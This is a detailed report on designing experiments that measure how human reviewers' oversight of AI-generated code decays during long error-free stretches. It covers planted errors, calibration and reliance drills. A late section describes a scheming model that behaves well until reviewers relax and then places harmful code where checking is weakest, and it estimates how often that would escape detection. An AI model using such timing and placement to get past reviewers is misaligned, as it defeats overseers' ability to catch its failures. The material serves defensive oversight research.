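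In May 2026, researchers published a plan for a more direct test of the stretch's length, measured in items. They would have 200 people look for simulated phishing emails with help from an AI system, and measure how a streak of accurate AI verdicts affects people's ability to catch a wrong one. No results are available so far. To isolate the effect of the streak, the same email misjudged by the AI would have to come after a short streak for some people and a long one for others.

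### Perfect or nearly perfect accuracy

A test of first failures needs an error-free stretch, and live output from a good model won't provide one. If each change has a 0.25% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in n changes is 1 − 0.9975ⁿ. This is 5% for the 19 changes before the early group's test, 36% for the middle group's 179 and 61% for the late group's 379, so most of the late group would see an unplanned error before the planned one. The designer should therefore choose the 399 correct changes in advance and have experts check them, which is much easier when every reviewer gets the same set.

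An error affects reviewers' view of the model only if they notice it. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of participants spotted the miss, while 67% spotted the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who didn't. A reviewer who overlooks an error on day two may therefore trust the model more by day three, just as if the code had been right. The miss may have been hard to see, so the 34% figure alone doesn't show that the good record made people careless.

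Noticing an error can change how people check. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. The researchers couldn't tell whether this effect lasts. The evidence from driving is mixed. In one of the experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, the car drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes and headed for a garbage bag after 30. Six of 16 drivers left the drift uncorrected, and five later hit the bag. The drift didn't make everyone alert, but it may have helped some drivers. No comparable group drove without it, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

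A perfect stretch is less realistic than one with occasional errors, and reviewers who know they are in a study may find 379 flawless changes suspicious. But adding errors makes it hard to separate the effect of a longer stretch from the effect of having seen more errors. If one change in 100 is wrong, the late group will have seen about four errors before the test, the middle group about two and the early group probably none. The company could run the main test with a perfect stretch, then repeat the late condition with a few minor errors to see whether the result holds.

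### Steady or varying accuracy

If the stretch does contain errors, their pattern affects how well people catch failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people over four 30-minute sessions of the flight simulation described earlier, in which engine monitoring was automated. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at catching the automation's failures than people with varying reliability.

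*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, each with 16 engine faults. In the constant condition, the automation caught 14 faults per block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the varying condition, it alternated between 9 and 14. After the fourth block, participants in the varying condition were catching over 80% of the faults the automation missed, while detection stayed low in the constant condition.

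In the constant condition, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two faults per block or seven. This is surprising because people usually find a larger share of targets when there are more of them. The result suggests that the steadiness of the automation mattered more than how often it failed, although a study with so few people could easily have missed a moderate difference.

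This experiment does have an early comparison, because every group had to catch the same kind of fault from the first block onwards. The constant and varying conditions didn't differ reliably in that block but did in all 11 that followed, so the faults themselves can't explain the gap. But even the more reliable automation missed a fault every five minutes on average, far more often than one wrong change in ten days. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable, but they hadn't tested reliability that high.

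In the last 20 minutes, the automation stopped catching any faults, so this is an example of a lasting late failure. People in the constant condition then improved but still did worse than the others. They now had 16 faults to catch in each block instead of two or seven, which gave them many chances to notice the failure, while a reviewer who meets a single wrong change has only one chance.

For code review, the designer should look at how the real model's errors cluster. Ten errors spread evenly over ten days might leave reviewers less alert than ten errors concentrated in two. If the company's records show that the model does well on routine changes and poorly on database code, the near-perfect version of the test should have the same pattern.

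### What the reviewers know about the model

Reviewers also form expectations from what the company says. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, isolated this effect in simulated air traffic control. The automation was meant to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft, and it missed only one. Instructions led participants to expect either constant or varying reliability, and the automation failed when they expected reliability to be either high or low. They caught the failure more often when they expected low reliability. Trust also grew with time on the task before the failure, so experience mattered too. But the study varied what people expected rather than how long the automation had worked, so it can't show the effect of a longer reliable stretch.

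This seems to conflict with Lau and Huang's finding that how often people miss targets depends on the true rate of targets, whatever the cues suggest. One possible explanation is that Lau and Huang's observers saw plenty of targets and could learn the rate themselves. Bowden's participants had never seen the automation fail, so they had only the instructions to go by. The same is true of the reviewers in the running example until they meet the wrong change, so a single sentence in the briefing could affect the result.

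Detailed warnings may still not be enough. In the largest experiment in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 60 drivers were taught in a classroom about a week beforehand that the car wouldn't brake for certain obstacles. After 30 minutes of nearly faultless automated driving on a test track, the car ahead pulled aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and 16 of the 60 drivers hit it. In the earlier experiment, five of 16 drivers hit the bag. Across both experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed, and all 21 had their eyes on the obstacle. The five from the earlier experiment commonly explained that they had trusted the car, realised too late that they had to act, or been unsure what their role required.

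None of these drivers met an obstacle in the first few minutes, so the half-hour of good driving may not have caused the crashes. Some drivers may have misunderstood the car's abilities from the start. Code reviewers could make a similar mistake if they notice an odd line but assume an automated test or a second reviewer will deal with it. The designer should tell reviewers plainly in the briefing whether anyone else will check the change after them, and can ask afterwards who they thought was responsible for catching errors.

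The simplest rule is to tell the test reviewers what the company tells its other staff about the model, including any accuracy figure. All three groups need identical instructions, and nobody should get a reminder to be careful on the day of the error.

### Whether reviewers learn how they did

A reviewer who approves 40 changes and hears nothing more can't tell whether the model is excellent or its errors are slipping past review. A daily message that all of yesterday's changes worked would give much stronger evidence of reliability and probably build trust faster. In many real jobs, this feedback arrives late or only when something breaks, so the designer should copy the delay that reviewers normally experience.

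Participants in the 1992 experiment could see when they had caught a fault but had little to tell them what they had missed. When they caught a fault, the pointer on the meter jumped back to the centre and stayed still for 1.5 seconds. If they missed it, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds. A code-review test without feedback on missed errors is similar, with the advantage that a reviewer who misses the incorrect change carries on as before.

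Responses to false alarms need even more care. During a perfect stretch, every flag is a false alarm. A reviewer who flags 10% of correct changes will raise about 2 false alarms before reaching the error in the early group, 18 in the middle group and 38 in the late group. If a programmer answers each one with "this is fine", reviewers in the late group may lose confidence in their own judgement and stop flagging doubtful changes, even if they read the code as carefully as before. To avoid this, the company can acknowledge each flag without saying whether it was right until the test ends. But if the company's programmers normally reply, a realistic test should include the replies, and the designer should treat them as one possible cause of any decline.

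### Other work and rewards

The gap between constant and varying automation, like the complacency described earlier, appeared only when people had other tasks. According to the 1992 report, the experimenters told participants to focus on the other tasks, steering and fuel, because the engine monitoring would be automatic, but also warned them that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision.

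A test in which people only review code could therefore miss a decline in the company's everyday work. The reviewers should have their usual competing tasks, such as writing their own code or answering messages, and these should be equally demanding on the first, fifth and tenth days. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." If the late group has a deadline on the day of the error and the early group doesn't, the deadline alone could lower the late group's hit rate.

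The effort needed to report an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer. If reviewers can approve a change with one click but must write a page to reject it, some may let a suspected error through. The designer should keep the company's normal procedure and record when reviewers start a rejection but don't finish it.

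Researchers often pay participants for good performance to give a simulation some stakes. In the air traffic control experiment reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students could earn a performance-based bonus of AU$5 to AU$20 on top of AU$40 or course credit. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show how much it improved their work. Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that half their payment depended on how well they drove in one high-risk drive, although everyone received the full amount. Drivers took over from the automation more often than in an earlier low-risk drive (3.3 times on average, against 1.3) and spent less of their time watching videos (27%, against 42%). But the high-risk drive also had heavy rain, poor visibility and small swerves, and it always came second, so the money may have contributed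 little to these differences.

Even a large bonus for catching errors can be a weak incentive when errors are rare. Suppose the company pays $40 for each error found, one change in 400 is wrong, and careful reading raises the chance of catching an error from 40% to 90%. Reading one change carefully earns a reviewer an extra 0.0025 × 0.5 × $40, or 5 cents on average. If it takes ten minutes, the reviewer has little financial reason to do it. Offering a bonus also alerts reviewers that there are errors to find. To test how reviewers ordinarily work, the company should keep their usual pay and responsibilities, and judge separately whether checking less was a reasonable response to those conditions.

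### People who leave, talk or expect a trap

Dropout is a bigger problem for the late group than for the early one, because people in the late group have nine more days to leave. In the first study by Nkusi and colleagues, 30 people accepted appointments but the analysis covered only 22, because three had missed at least one drive and technical problems ruled out another five. Losses like these can bias the result if careful and careless people leave at different rates. Suppose the late group starts with 20 reviewers who would each have an 80% chance of catching the error and 20 who would each have a 30% chance, for an expected hit rate of 55%. If ten of the less careful reviewers leave, the expected hit rate among the remaining 30 is 63%, and the decline looks smaller than it is. If conscientious people get bored and leave first, the decline looks larger.

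Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people leave after they are assigned. The company can reduce the losses by paying reviewers for completing the whole period and letting them make up missed days at the end. All 120 also review the same 19 correct changes on their first morning, so the designer can check whether those who later left were faster or less careful from the start.

Reviewers who work together will talk about the test, and one who finds a serious error may tell the whole team. The participants in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* were all Volvo Cars employees, and the researchers asked them not to tell colleagues the real purpose until a later date. The staggered schedule gives better protection because everyone meets the error on the same day, so a warning has only a few hours to spread. But by the time the early group starts, the late group has worked with the model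 for nine days and may have told the early group that it never makes mistakes. Participants should therefore come from separate teams or offices where possible, with people from each place assigned randomly to the three groups. If they must share an office, it may be safer to start everyone together and keep all flags private.

Suspicion is harder to prevent, because people who take part in experiments often expect a surprise. In Nkusi and colleagues' first study, drivers glanced away from the road for longer by the third and fourth drives, but in the fifth their glances resembled those in the second, even before the car failed. The researchers suggest that drivers expected something unusual because they knew it was the last session. That expectation could also have made them readier for the barrier, in which case the results understate how slowly they would normally react.

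The running example has the same weakness, since the late group gets the error on the last of the ten days. To fix this, the company can book all the reviewers for 12 days and use only the first ten for the test. It can also check the records for signs of suspicion. If the late group spends longer on each change on the morning of day ten, before the wrong change appears, than it did on day nine, its members may have been expecting a trap.

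After the test, but before explaining its purpose, the designer should ask reviewers what they thought it was about and when they first thought so. Reviewers who are told about the planted error first may say they suspected it all along. Even honest answers can mislead, because reviewers who caught the error have more reason to guess the purpose than those who missed it. Removing everyone who reported suspicion would therefore exclude many reviewers who caught the error and artificially lower the hit rate. The designer should instead keep everyone in the main result and report separately how many suspected a trap before they reached the error.

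## Designing the failure

All 120 reviewers in the running example see the same faulty change, so the result depends on what is wrong with it. If the error crashes the program at startup, nearly everyone will catch it on both day one and day ten. If it affects one customer in a million, almost nobody will catch it on either day. The decay curve is flat in both cases, even if the reviewers have stopped checking carefully.

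### The main choices

| Choice | In the code example |
|---|---|
| Silent or visible | The change passes the automated tests, or a failed test points to the error |
| One wrong output or a lasting fall in accuracy | One change in 400 is wrong, or one in ten is wrong from day six onwards |
| Sudden or gradual | The error rate jumps on day six, or climbs from day to day |
| Obvious or subtle | A function returns nothing at all, or it goes wrong only when one booking starts as another ends |
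| Random or placed where checking is weakest | The designer draws the faulty change by lot, or puts the error in the kind of file that reviewers skim |

A visible failure mainly tests whether people respond to an alarm, so a test of oversight normally needs a silent one. Some silent failures are easier to notice than others. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1968 experiment in which pilots monitored an autopilot during simulated landings. When the autopilot made the aircraft drift by a quarter of a degree per second, the pilots missed 5 of 216 failures. When it stopped controlling the aircraft, they missed 39 of 216, and without a warning light they took about twice as long to notice (15.7 seconds on average, against 7.2).

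An autopilot that has stopped working may be harder to notice because at first nothing looks wrong. The closest equivalent in code is an omission, such as a missing check on a customer's age, because there is no faulty line for the reviewer to spot. In the search-feed experiment described earlier, people noticed the automation's missed target only half as often as its false alarm. A designer who wants a subtle error should therefore decide whether to make it an omission or an incorrect output.

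The severity of a failure affects how quickly people respond. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, had drivers supervise a simulated car whose automatic steering went wrong on a bend without any alert. By their estimates, a driver whose car would leave the lane in 4 seconds took over after about 2.2 seconds, and a driver with 8 seconds took over after about 4.8. Response times also varied more when the failure was mild. The drivers almost always stayed on the road, but every trial contained some steering error and they were watching for it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often people miss a failure they don't expect.

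Whether the failure is one wrong output or a lasting decline in quality determines what counts as catching it. A reviewer catches a single wrong output by flagging it. During a lasting decline, a reviewer can flag several wrong outputs without realising that the model has become worse, so the test has to record both the flags and whether the reviewer noticed the decline.

### A deployed model that got worse

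Real failures can combine several of these features. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and told users about it. On March 26 it released a change that should have deleted the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted older reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had done things. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which later turned out to lower the score on one evaluation by 3%.

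Only the first of these was announced. Each change was sudden, but they reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems.

The March 26 bug passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. Nobody hid it there deliberately, but a bug that affected every session would probably not have survived the tests. Earlier checks remove many of the easy errors, so those that reach a human reviewer are not a random sample of the model's errors. To imitate ordinary errors, a designer should draw from those that got past the company's existing checks, such as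 bugs that customers reported after release.

An incident in 2025 had some more obvious symptoms and got worse over time. Willison (2025) quotes a status notice from Anthropic saying that a bug had lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact from August 29. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the three faults behind that summer's complaints put odd characters or broken code in some outputs and made the system select lower-quality responses more often than it should have. A reviewer could spot the odd characters or broken code at a glance, but a slightly worse answer is hard to recognise without a better one to compare it with.

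### How hard the error should be

In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, how often participants caught and fixed a defect depended heavily on the defect. Each of the six tasks had a different silent defect, and each of the 36 participants encountered two, which produced 71 usable results. Participants caught and fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%), but the rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%.

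The hardest defect to catch was in a function that merged overlapping class times in the same room. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so two classes that ran back to back became one. Only 1 of 12 participants caught it. The easiest was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 caught it. Participants' confidence hardly reflected the difference, with average ratings between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on all six tasks.

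Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | First half (36 tasks) | Second half (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

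Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages, which brings the total to 28.

Most of the losses came between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Even a relevant check could miss the defect. Testing the billing function with a cancelled charge wouldn't have revealed it, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero and wasn't. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

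A test of declining oversight should record what reviewers ran and which inputs they used, because counting checks isn't enough. About the same share of participants did some extra checking in both halves of the session (92% and 91%), but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Over ten days of good code, recognition could instead fall while checking stays as frequent. Reviewers might still run every change on day ten, but only with the example that came with it.

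The stages also affect scoring. In four tasks, participants recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. A test of detection should count those as catches, so a reviewer only needs to flag the wrong change and say roughly what is wrong with it. Asking for a reason prevents lucky flags from counting.

### Calibrating the error on fresh reviewers

Dissanayake and colleagues ran a pilot, but it didn't show how much the defects differed in difficulty. It involved only six people. If each met two silent defects, as in the main experiment, there were only about two attempts at each defect.

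A designer should therefore try out each candidate error on a larger number of fresh reviewers, then use the same error in every group. These reviewers should work under the same conditions as the early group, with the error as the 20th change on their first morning and no hint that anything is wrong. They also need similar skills to the people in the main test, since beginners in the coding experiment caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Nobody who takes part in this trial can join the main test, because the failure there would no longer be their first.

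An error that about 75% of fresh reviewers catch would be a good choice, because the catch rate could fall a long way. If nine days of correct code halved the chance of catching it, the expected number of catches in a group of 40 would drop from 30 to 15. For an error with an 8% catch rate, the number would drop from about three to one or two, a difference that chance could easily produce. An error that every fresh reviewer catches is also a poor choice, because someone who is only skimming may still notice it.

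The calibration group has to be fairly large. If 9 of 12 reviewers catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 43% to 95%. If 30 of 40 do, it runs from 59% to 87%.

A low catch rate can also mean that even an attentive reviewer had little chance of finding the error. To check this, the designer can show several experienced reviewers five changes, tell them that one is wrong, and ask them to find it with only the information that ordinary reviewers have. If most of them can't, the designer should choose another error.

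Reviewers must also agree that the planted error is an error. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched online videos of a robot that was supposed to put a disposable plastic bottle in the trash. In one video meant to show a failure, the robot threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table. 42% of the people who saw this judged it a success, so the researchers added two other versions, in which the robot threw away a stapler or put a marker in a mug. The equivalent in code review is a change that breaks an unwritten convention. Some reviewers may notice the change and approve it because they don't mind, and the test would wrongly record a miss. The planted error should break a requirement that the reviewers have in writing.

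Giving different groups different errors can make the hit rate fall even if everyone checks equally well throughout. For example, it would drop from about 75% to 8% if the early group got the billing defect and the late group got the one with class times. Using only one error avoids this problem, but the result might not apply to other errors. A compromise is to calibrate four errors and give each one to ten reviewers in every group. The groups then remain comparable, and the designer can see whether the hit rate declines for all four errors or only for some.

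Designers should also measure how difficult each error is for AI reviewers, and measure it again if they switch to a newer model or give it more of the surrounding code. After finding the cause of the March 26 bug, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

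### A lasting or gradual fall in accuracy

When a model becomes less accurate, a reviewer has to tell a real decline from a run of bad luck, which people are not very good at. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 20 students watched a robot in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. Once the students felt they knew how accurate the robot was, its accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same, and they had to say which.

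Participants were right 67% of the time when accuracy changed by 50 percentage points and 48% of the time when it changed by 25. When it hadn't changed, they were right only 36% of the time, about the same as guessing among the three answers. They typically decided after watching five to seven objects, which is too few to judge from. If half of a company's reviewers reported a decline in a model that had become worse, that alone would prove little, because many might have said the same about a model that hadn't changed. A test of a lasting decline therefore needs a control group whose model stays as good as before.

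*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such a control. The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. In each scenario, they first spent at least 60 trials learning the aid's accuracy, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked each of the aid's verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become permanently worse.

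Tan and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which converts a score x into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of a report = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For reports made at any point in the 100 trials, the score depends on the starting accuracy and on the size of the fall in percentage points:

x = −0.788 + 0.312 × fall (from 75%)

x = −2.359 + 0.514 × fall (from 90%)

For a 5-point fall from 90%, x is −2.359 + 2.570 = 0.211, which gives a probability of 55%. The other predictions follow in the same way:

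| Fall in accuracy | Reports a failure, from 75% | Reports a failure, from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People who started with the 90% accurate aid were more reluctant to report a failure than people who started at 75%, but they were better at telling a real fall from none. They look worse at noticing a decline if we read only the middle row, but people who started at 75% were also much more likely to report a failure when nothing had changed. If we treat reports after a 5-point fall as hits and reports after no fall as false alarms, the criterion c is about 0.0 from the 75% start and 0.6 from the 90% start. Sensitivity, d′, is about 1.0 from the 75% start and 1.5 from the 90% start. Tan and colleagues also suggest that high initial reliability made people's criterion more conservative.

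The difference in sensitivity makes sense, because a 5-point drop in accuracy is a larger proportional increase in errors for a more accurate aid. Over 100 trials, expected errors rise by 50% with the more accurate aid, from 10 to 15, but by only 20% with the other, from 25 to 30.

Tan and colleagues summarise each curve by the fall at which half of people would report a failure. After 100 trials, this threshold is 2.5 points from the 75% start and 4.6 points from the 90% start. These thresholds have the same weakness as the middle row, because the 2.5-point figure partly reflects people's readiness to report a failure when there is none. After 20 trials, the estimates are 18.2 and 15.7 points, but both are extrapolations because no fall in the experiment was larger than 10 points.

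The predictions are also for a typical participant, and people varied widely. For a 5-point fall from 90%, the predicted chance of a report is 16% for someone one standard deviation more reluctant to report than average, and 89% for someone one standard deviation more willing. With differences this large, a comparison between small groups could easily mislead.

Each participant knew that failures might occur and went through 12 scenarios, so the experiment doesn't measure responses to a first failure. Their aid was also wrong far more often than the model in the code example. The loss of accuracy was silent and lasting, but it didn't grow during the 100 trials, so the results don't show how well people notice a slow decline.

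To study how code reviewers respond when an AI model slowly gets worse, a designer could compare three groups after five days of correct changes. Over the next five days, the sudden group gets four wrong changes a day, the gradual group gets 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 (also 20 in total), and the control group gets none. If a reviewer catches each error with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, the chance of catching nothing in the first two days is 0.6⁸, or about 2%, in the sudden group and 0.6³, or about 22%, in the gradual group. The gradual group would therefore take longer to notice the decline even if its members checked just as carefully. A fairer measure than time is the number of wrong changes each reviewer receives before reporting that the model has become worse. Reviewers should report this through the company's usual channel, because a daily question about the model's quality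 would prompt them to look for errors.

### Testing the same person again

Testing each reviewer twice would save a lot of money. Whether this works depends on how long a failure affects reviewers, and several experiments suggest that the most noticeable effects fade quickly.

In the coding experiment, participants seemed more alert right after a visible failure, but not once a correct task had followed it, though very few people were in the second situation. Across all the tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught almost the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). If a visible failure does make people more careful, the effect may not last beyond the next correct task.

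Ebinger and colleagues measured recovery in more detail. In the last drive of their experiment, the car swerved twice, for about 20 seconds each time. They tracked recovery in the 20 drivers whose car swerved early in the drive. These drivers' trust dropped after the first swerve, was already rising again ten seconds after the second one ended, and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. They also watched the road more when the car failed, then went back to watching it less just as quickly. By the end, the time they spent watching the road was not reliably different from the time they spent at the start.

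A failure may still have a small effect after trust seems to have returned. After the first video, Violette and colleagues showed every participant two more videos, in which the robot succeeded. By then, 95% of participants were willing to bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. But on a scale from −5 to 5, those whose first video had shown only a failure averaged 3.9, while those who had seen the robot succeed in every video, sometimes after first failing, averaged 4.6.

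None of these experiments shows that people who have recovered their trust will respond to the next error as if it were their first. A reviewer who has caught a serious error knows that the model can make one, and may have guessed that the company is running a test. A second error therefore tests how well people oversee a model they have already seen fail, and the designer should report that separately from the first-failure result.

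Retesting only the reviewers who missed the first error produces a misleading decline in the hit rate, even though as far as they know the model has never failed. In the mixed group from the dropout example, 20 careful reviewers each have an 80% chance of catching an error and 20 less careful ones each have a 30% chance, so the expected hit rate is 55%. On average 18 people miss the first error, 4 of them careful and 14 less careful. If those 18 meet an equally difficult error a week later and check exactly as before, their expected hit rate is (4 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.3) / 18, or 41%, which is 14 points lower.

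The after-effects of a failure matter even when each person takes the test only once. If one of the model's changes fails an automated test just before the planted error, reviewers may be unusually alert when they reach the error. All groups should therefore see the same changes in the hours before it, and none of those changes should fail a visible check.

### Failures placed where checking is weakest

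So far the planted error has represented an honest mistake, but a model might also fail on purpose. A model trying to get harmful code past its reviewers would have a reason to behave well until they relaxed, and then to put the code where they were least likely to look. To test for this, the designer has to place the error where checking is weakest, because an error at a random place doesn't represent such a model, however subtle it is.

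Going by the coding experiment, a model that produced the six silent defects equally often would get about 61% of them past the participants, while one that always produced the defect hardest to catch would succeed about 92% of the time. An average hit rate can therefore make oversight look much better than it would be against a model that chooses its failures to avoid detection.

The designer can use the company's review records to find the weak spots. These might show that reviewers spend 30 seconds on configuration files and ten minutes on payment code, or that they approve long changes faster per line than short ones. The designer could also ask an experienced engineer to study the records and choose where to hide the error. This assumes that the model knows as much about the reviewers as the engineer does, so the result is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

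The designer should then measure the weakest spot again with new reviewers, because the lowest of several estimates is often low partly by chance. If all six defects in the coding experiment had been equally hard to catch, with a true catch rate of 39%, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that some defect was caught by at most one of the 12 participants.

This kind of test conflicts with the calibration rule. An error that only 8% of fresh reviewers catch shows how bad oversight can be, but leaves almost no room to measure a decline. One solution is to use a moderately difficult error and vary the file it appears in. In every group, half the reviewers could get it in a file that people normally read closely, and the other half in one that they tend to skim. If the hit rate falls from 75% to 65% in the first kind of file and from 60% to 20% in the second, reviewers have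 mostly cut back where they were already checking least. A model that waited for the right moment could exploit that, and a test with randomly placed errors might show only a modest decline.

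## Planting known errors to trace the decline

A single late failure yields one result per reviewer, so the three-group schedule needs 120 people to produce three points on the decay curve. A company can learn more from each person by planting known errors, called seeded errors, throughout the ten days and recording which ones the reviewer flags. If 2% of the changes contain a planted error, 40 reviewers see 320 of them between them, or about 32 a day, which is enough for a rough curve. But the model then appears to go wrong about once in every 50 changes, so reviewers may check it more carefully than they would check a model with a perfect record.

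### Blank trials and artificial signals

Psychologists have long slipped items with known answers into their experiments. EBSCO's *Signal detection theory* describes hearing tests in which a light comes on and the participant says whether a sound came with it. Some of these are catch trials, which have no sound and so expose anyone who says yes every time. When catch trials are common, people say yes less often, so they report fewer real sounds as well as fewer imaginary ones, even though the sounds are as loud as before.

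Nearly every change that a code reviewer sees is correct, so the test should plant faulty changes rather than more correct ones. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. Gerald Weinberg proposed much the same for programmers at the start of the 1970s, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*. A system would add random errors to a program and keep a hidden record of them. This would counter programmers' overconfidence, and the rate at which they found the planted errors would show how quickly they were finding unknown ones.

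Weinberg's two purposes conflict, because planted errors that keep people alert can't show how alert they would have been without them. In a two-hour monitoring experiment with 82 students, real signals had a probability of 2% and artificial ones 8%. Artificial signals that looked identical to the real ones improved detection of the real ones. An employer would welcome this improvement, but an experimenter measuring the natural decline has to correct for it.

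### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have planted errors to find out how much their peer reviewers notice. In 1998 Godlee et al. introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses, and none spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. One of the five groups of reviewers received the paper in the journal's usual way, and only that group didn't know about the study. The groups' performance didn't differ significantly, so people who know they are in a study may not be much more thorough.

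A reviewer can also notice an error without reporting it. One of the reviewers wrote in Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller account. A code reviewer might also reject a change at the first bug and stop reading, so each planted change should contain only one error.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ the same three papers over the course of the study. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third. Some reviewers had received training after the first paper, but the training had only a small effect.

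The papers contained different errors, and those in the third may have been easier to spot, which could explain why detection seems to hold steady or improve slightly in these figures. A designer who plants several errors should therefore vary their order, so that each error comes early for some reviewers and late for others.

### Cancers planted in routine screening

Breast screening is more like code review, because radiologists judge one case after another and very few contain a cancer. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) gave fictitious names and records to 50 mammograms with a cancer and 50 without, then slipped them into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case in the normal workflow. Each case went to only one radiologist, and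 they missed 30% of the planted cancers.

Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a study session of about three hours. This time they missed 12% of the cancers. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic could be detected, since all six radiologists found the same seven of them in the study session and at least one found each of the other eight. A company can run a similar check by giving the planted errors its reviewers missed to other reviewers, in a session where errors are common.

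Evans and colleagues concluded that the rarity of cancer was a likely cause of many misses in the clinic. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases there and 27% in the study session, though the difference was not statistically significant. Using the formulas given earlier, the criterion c is 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, which fits the usual effect of rarity. But d′ is also lower in the clinic (1.4, against 1.8), which may be due to chance or to other differences between the settings.

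A cleaner comparison would have been very hard to arrange. If half the mammograms in the clinic had shown cancer, the radiologists would have known at once that something was odd. Making cancers rare in the study session would have required the radiologists to read thousands of healthy cases.

The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Evans and colleagues considered this change too small to affect how the radiologists worked, but it means that roughly 70% of the cancers they encountered in those months were planted. The whole department still received only five or six planted cancers a month, far too few to trace how detection changed from week to week.

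### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting errors in AI output at work. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI system's output worse to see whether people follow bad advice when they would have done better on their own. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff.

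To run a drill, an organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant. It then assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm and helps people who relied on the AI too much. In one hypothetical example, doctors use an AI system to draft replies to patients, and the drill plants a small but important medical error in about one draft in 1,000. The email system blocks all sending during the drill and flags a doctor who tries to send the faulty draft. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would face about one drill a month. A hospital could pool many doctors' results but would learn little about how any one doctor's checking changed.

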